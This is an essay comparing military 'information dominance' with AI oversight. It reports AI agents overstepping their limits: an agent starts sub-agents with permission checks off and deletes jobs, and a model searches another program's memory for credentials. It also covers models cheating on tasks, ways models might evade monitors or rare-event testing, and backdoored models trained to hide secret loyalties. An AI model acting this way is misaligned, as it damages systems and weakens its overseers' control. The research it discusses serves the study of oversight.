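Anthropic has the same ambition that preceded the Army's mistake. Before AI can greatly accelerate AI research, the company plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble. But the same plan includes stronger security against theft and more attacks on its own safeguards, so the company does not expect to rely on the logs alone.

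Anthropic did more than promise better monitoring after the summer's incidents. It paused its riskier tests, moved the most dangerous ones to stronger isolation and asked outside evaluators to cut the internet connection by default. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic was adding protection, though partly because events had shown that some was missing, whereas the Army in 2003 was cutting heavy units because it expected to gain knowledge it did not yet have.

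The trade may be less obvious in AI. People can count the tanks an army scraps, but nothing visible disappears when a developer gives up protection by letting agents do more without asking. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that an AI model, rather than people, now does most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. If so, the company has replaced human review with a safeguard that is faster and perhaps better at finding ordinary bugs, but more likely to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. The company may have made the change more because of the volume of code than because it trusts the AI reviewer, but the effect on safety is the same.

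There is also a respectable argument for depending on detection. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog predicts that if an early, very capable system is misaligned enough to do irreparable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. Developers could then get by without understanding their models deeply. This requires much less than complete visibility, since one clear warning sign would be enough. But it works only if developers apply the right technique before the harm occurs and then stop when they see the warning, and that last step is the one that failed in the AWACS.

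### Safeguards that fail together

A developer can reply that no single safeguard has to be very good. Suppose each safeguard misses one harmful act in ten. If their misses are independent, two safeguards together miss one in 100, and three miss one in 1,000. This is a strong argument for keeping several safeguards, and it doesn't depend on complete oversight.

It does need the safeguards to fail separately. Let *m* be the miss rate of each safeguard in normal conditions, *n* the number of safeguards, and *c* the chance that some common cause disables them all at once. Then:

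P(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

The table takes *m* as 10% and compares full independence with a 1% chance of a common failure.

| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With the common cause, a fourth safeguard is almost worthless. The developer would gain far more by halving the 1%.

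Anthropic has already had failures of this kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Some old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were not monitored either. One of them deleted many other jobs, and people found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no record. It has since added blocks that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

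In a much longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors rating Claude's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A single setting had turned off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught, so nobody noticed. The Next Web reported the failure in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept, another model flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. It still had to raise one of the risk ratings it had published in February, when nobody knew the filters were off.

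Using AI to watch AI creates another shared cause of failure. A monitor trained on the same data and with the same methods as the agent it watches may miss the same things or be persuaded by the same arguments. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company runs several monitors over each session, including older models, which should help somewhat. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities also matters here, because a model that could plan without leaving traces in its text might pass the alignment tests and get past the monitors for the same reason. Two apparently separate grounds for confidence would then fail together.

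People can make safeguards depend on each other even when the equipment keeps them separate. The AWACS, the electronic check, and visual checks by the lead pilot and the wingman were all supposed to protect the helicopters over Iraq. But the lead pilot took the wingman's reply as confirmation, and the wingman trusted the lead pilot, so the second visual check added very little.

Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they depend on different things. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which works whether or not anyone understands what an agent is trying to do. Dougherty similarly advises the Pentagon to build several small networks that can each work alone, and to train units to keep fighting when the links between them break.

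A developer can also plant attacks to measure some of the overlap between safeguards' failures. Suppose two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 planted attacks. If they fail independently, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 60 get past both, the second safeguard catches only 40 of the 100 that the first misses, and the pair misses six times as many attacks as expected from their separate scores. Such a test would have revealed the contractors' missing filters only if somebody had run it on the contractors' own connection with the setting unchanged.

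## What overseers of AI have that armies lacked

In Millennium Challenge, Joint Forces Command had to ask a retired Marine to imagine how an enemy would fight, whereas an AI developer can test the actual model it is worried about. This difference could be enough to invalidate the analogy between war and AI oversight, which depends on overseers gaining little understanding or control from recording more.

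Suppose American planners had owned a perfect copy of every Iraqi officer before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They could have ordered a copy to blow up a bridge over the Euphrates, seen whether it obeyed, then reset it and tried a different order. They could have reduced its fear of Saddam Hussein to see whether its response changed. They could have given some copies a secret loyalty and checked whether American interrogators discovered it. If they disliked what they found, they could have retrained the real officers before the war began.

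A developer can do something close to all of this. It has every weight of its model, can record every activation, can run as many copies as it can afford, and can use other AI systems to study the results. We can't learn how well these methods work from the wars of the 1990s and 2000s, so the evidence has to come from AI research.

### Altering one feature

AI developers can remove knowledge from a model, which no army has ever done to an enemy's engineers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a method called PISCES that finds the features for a dangerous subject and edits them out of the model's weights. It brought accuracy on the chosen subjects close to chance and left general abilities intact. Developers can also amplify a feature. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden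 Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

But owning a model's numbers is not enough to predict what changing them will do. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a programming job, so it searched another program's memory for them. A feature that researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Anthropic found that this behaviour became less common both when researchers suppressed the feature and when they amplified it. With the feature suppressed, the model did not consider the search at all, and with it amplified, the model often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

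Boosting the patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model more likely to do something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, while boosting frustration or paranoia made it less likely. A developer who tried to make this model safer by making it calmer would therefore have made it more dangerous. The researchers had not expected this result. Anthropic suspects that the negative patterns push the model to stop and think, which is plausible.

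The experiments at least exposed the wrong expectation, which inspecting the activations alone could not have done. But they may not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Barez and colleagues report that such adjustments often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to design them. They also warn that a developer who has analysed some of a model's circuits may believe the model is safe when the dangerous behaviour comes from a part nobody has explored.

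### Running the same moment again

Overseers of AI can rerun a model from a chosen point and test earlier versions of it, whereas an intelligence service cannot question an enemy officer as he was before he joined the army. To study destructive actions, Anthropic took transcripts of its own staff's sessions, cut each one off just before the damage, and had the model continue from there repeatedly. The model did less damage when it reasoned before acting. Anthropic also gave unfinished transcripts of various kinds of misbehaviour to a version of the model from before its later training. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than that version, but was slightly less prone to concealment and destruction. In some cases, a simple search of the training data found examples that had reinforced the bad behaviour.

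The AI investigator that Karvonen and colleagues built automates much of this work. It tries 5 to 15 edited prompts per case, at a cost of one or two dollars. In one case, a model had invented a file name because its instructions required an answer with "NO other text". When the investigator removed that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Overseers can accept this result without interpreting activations or relying much on the investigator's judgement, because the evidence comes from running the model.

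A developer can restore the text of a session exactly, but not always the websites, files and other agents involved, as OpenAI acknowledged of its replays. Rare behaviour is another difficulty. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in *n* sessions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in one in a million sessions, 10,000 test runs have about a 1% chance of showing it, while ten million real sessions will contain about ten cases.

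A model could try to evade testing by deliberately misbehaving very rarely. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time, over 4,000 runs. The models never took the action unless the prompt supplied a random string or a method for making random choices. With a suggested method, Mythos Preview took it in 18 runs, or 0.45%. So the models of April 2026 seemed unable to evade testing this way without help. But an ordinary flaw can be rare without any such skill, because it may appear only in response to an unusual request.

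### Planting flaws to test the auditors

Unlike the Americans in the Shah-i-Kot valley, a developer that deliberately plants a flaw in a model knows what there is to find, so it can measure how often auditors miss it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 copies of Llama 3.3, a model whose weights Meta has released. They trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and then trained it not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each copy and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the auditor's results with ordinary chat alone and with some of the tools the researchers added.

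| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's side of a conversation, with similar help | 53.2% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used the developer's control over what the model reads and writes, without examining its activations. One target model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor had it write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that clue. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but made the auditor slightly worse on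 the targets most effectively trained not to confess.

Auditors sometimes failed even when they had the evidence. One target grew peppier as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The targets with altered activations often confessed to faults they did not have, and auditors wasted time on those.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor would probably do better. The larger doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces in its activations that reveal the subject. Natural flaws may arise from a huge mixture of training data and leave no such traces.

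In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success of interpretability tools depends on the way a quirk is planted. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly. They often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise. They usually did much worse when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

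These models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently. But in models of up to 27 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues got no help with natural behaviour from tools that had helped other auditors find planted quirks. This is probably because a planted quirk shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, while a natural mistake is usually caused by something already in the prompt. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking that a doctored model's activations look natural. Until such checks are common, success rates on planted flaws will probably overstate success on natural ones.

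### AI systems as readers

If a model contains a billion concepts and examining each takes a minute, one person working day and night would need about 1,900 years. Ten thousand AI agents working at the same speed would need ten weeks. Sceptics within interpretability research exclude research by AI from their forecast, since they cannot predict what thousands of years' worth of expert work by AI systems would discover. This is a large concession, because their pessimism rests mostly on the results of human research. The Pentagon could never have hired enough analysts to make a comparable difference.

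More labour helps most when somebody can check the answers. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, but there is no similar way to verify that a feature stands for deception. Ten thousand agents could produce a billion labels in ten weeks, but their overseers would be unable to verify them this way. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, an AI investigator's explanation has to predict what the model does when the prompt changes, which suggests a way to check explanations, at least for behaviour.

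They also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, including the one in which it answered English questions in Russian. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour, without access to activations. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but the cases are still weaker evidence for reading activations than they first appeared. Barez and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable AI auditor would make deception hard to hide, but they accept that today's tools for reading internals do not clearly help such auditors.

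Overseers also have to decide which AI to trust as an auditor. Karvonen and colleagues point out that only a model of roughly equal ability can investigate a developer's most capable model, and the auditor may well have to be a copy of that model. If the model has a hidden aim, the copy has it too. The developer can use an older model instead, though it may miss more. The developer can also plant flaws in the material the auditor reviews and see whether it reports them, but this tests the auditor's honesty only if it can't tell which flaws are planted.

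### Retraining, and the limits of possession

Retraining can help a developer find a fault as well as correct it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods.

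Developers can train a model to predict its own behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, the model's predictions improved on kinds of prompts that the training had not covered. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that either model had special access to its own workings.

Retraining can also backfire. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that training meant to make a model more consistent may strengthen any bad behaviour it already has. And anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, for good or harmful purposes. Sheshadri and colleagues needed only 6,000 sample conversations to give a copy of Llama a secret loyalty.

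Once a company releases a model's weights, it can still study its own copy, but it cannot see, stop or correct what other people do with theirs. Release also helps oversight, because much of the independent research on auditing depends on open models. Oversight is limited in a different way when an agent works in outside systems. OpenAI had a record of what its agent did to the Australian Medicare portal, but the server belonged to the government, and OpenAI could not restore it to an earlier state. Most people affected by an AI agent have neither the model's weights nor a record of what the agent did.

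### What information technology did for armies

Information technology did help armies, so the military half of the comparison also needs correcting. In the paper that attacked the doctrine, McMaster wrote that advances in command technology had "vastly improved the agility and interoperability of units" in Iraq. Commanders could see images in real time and knew where their own troops were. Air planners could change plans quickly, and the attacks on Iraq's leaders showed that forces could act on fresh intelligence. McMaster wanted the Pentagon to keep investing in this technology but drop the assumption of near-certainty.

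This was an early verdict, and it seems to conflict with RAND's finding that front-line units had a poor picture of the enemy. Both can be true if the clearest gains were in tracking friendly troops, who have every reason to report where they are. In this respect, an AI agent on its developer's own computers is more like a friendly unit than an enemy one, at least until training gives it some reason to hide. But even friendly units can be misidentified, as the Black Hawks over Iraq were.

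### Is the battlefield in Ukraine transparent?

Drones over Ukraine have come closer to Owens's vision than anything the Pentagon had in 2003. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) calls the battlefield "partially transparent". In May 2026, so many drones were watching and striking the area within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front that anyone there was in danger. Neither army had been able to gather large forces within 30 kilometres of the front, and Russian attacks usually began with one to three soldiers creeping forward under cover. A comment from the British defence institute RUSI, *Four years of war in Ukraine* (2026), also describes a "very transparent, lethal battle space".

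Ukraine also has something like the shared picture that network-centric warfare promised. Its Delta software combines drone video, sensors and weapons systems in a single display, and the defence ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that Delta and a better command structure have improved Ukrainian planning. Russia's advance slowed from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, not counting areas its soldiers had only infiltrated. Ukraine's strikes on supply routes and air defences also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to information.

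The best evidence against the transparent battlefield is Ukraine's invasion of the Russian region of Kursk. Ukrainian troops crossed the border on 6 August 2024 and advanced up to 35 kilometres within days. An estimated 11,000 took part. *Ukraine's Kursk Incursion* (Evans, 2025) notes that Russian authorities reportedly knew troops were gathering across the border. Russia had beaten off smaller raids and apparently could not imagine a large one. *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (2024), a study by the US Army's TRADOC, adds that only a few senior officers planned the attack and that the soldiers seem to have learned of it hours beforehand. Within a fortnight, a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the term "transparent battlefield" inaccurate because seeing more is not the same as understanding.

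Kursk was a favourable case for surprise because conscripts and border guards held a thinly defended frontier, far from the most heavily watched parts of the front. The surprise also wore off. By February 2025 Russia had assembled about 78,000 troops, including 11,000 North Koreans, and retaken more than half of the ground Ukraine had taken. In March it drove the Ukrainians back.

Later evidence from the main front is mixed. In the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, Ukrainian soldiers describe how cloud and rain in late 2025 grounded their drones and let Russians slip through in larger groups. In March 2026 Ukraine got armoured vehicles 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions, which would have been impossible a year before. It had first attacked Russian air defences and drone operators, and it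 was learning to dominate the air over a small area for a short time. An army can evidently lose its view of the battlefield when it most needs it. These were small actions, and Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) cautions that an advantage in drones is not yet a strategic breakthrough.

Military writers also disagree about whether drones have made deception obsolete. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal argues that they haven't, because deception works by influencing the enemy's decisions. Two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute make the same point, using the Normandy landings as an example. The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops in southern England, so they used false radio traffic and an imaginary army under General Patton to persuade the Germans that the main attack would come at Calais. Although the Germans saw a great deal, they kept their reserves in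 the wrong place.

Both sides in the debate over Ukraine have a point. It is now extremely difficult to move a column of tanks near the front without being seen. But Russia could see troops gathering near Kursk without knowing what they were for. Libicki raised the same problem in 1995, using pickup trucks as his example.

### What the comparison can still show

AI developers can experiment on copies of the systems they oversee, and may soon have far more research labour to study them. The Pentagon could not have experimented on a copy of the Iraqi army, however good its sensors were. The failure of military information dominance therefore does not show that near-complete visibility into AI is impossible. It is also no basis for predicting how often AI oversight will fail. Developers can estimate the share of sabotage a monitor will miss by running experiments, and the share of al Qaeda positions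 that surveillance missed in Afghanistan has no bearing on that figure.

Military history is a better guide to the people who oversee AI than to the models themselves. A developer can rerun and retrain its model, but it can't do the same with a manager who ignores a warning or a team that tests only for the flaws it has thought of. The Russian failure at Kursk was of this human kind, and so was the American failure at Minab, if the September reports are right. A shortage of sensors didn't cause these failures, so perfect sensors would not have prevented them.

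Nor does an advantage help until someone uses it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched its own old records.
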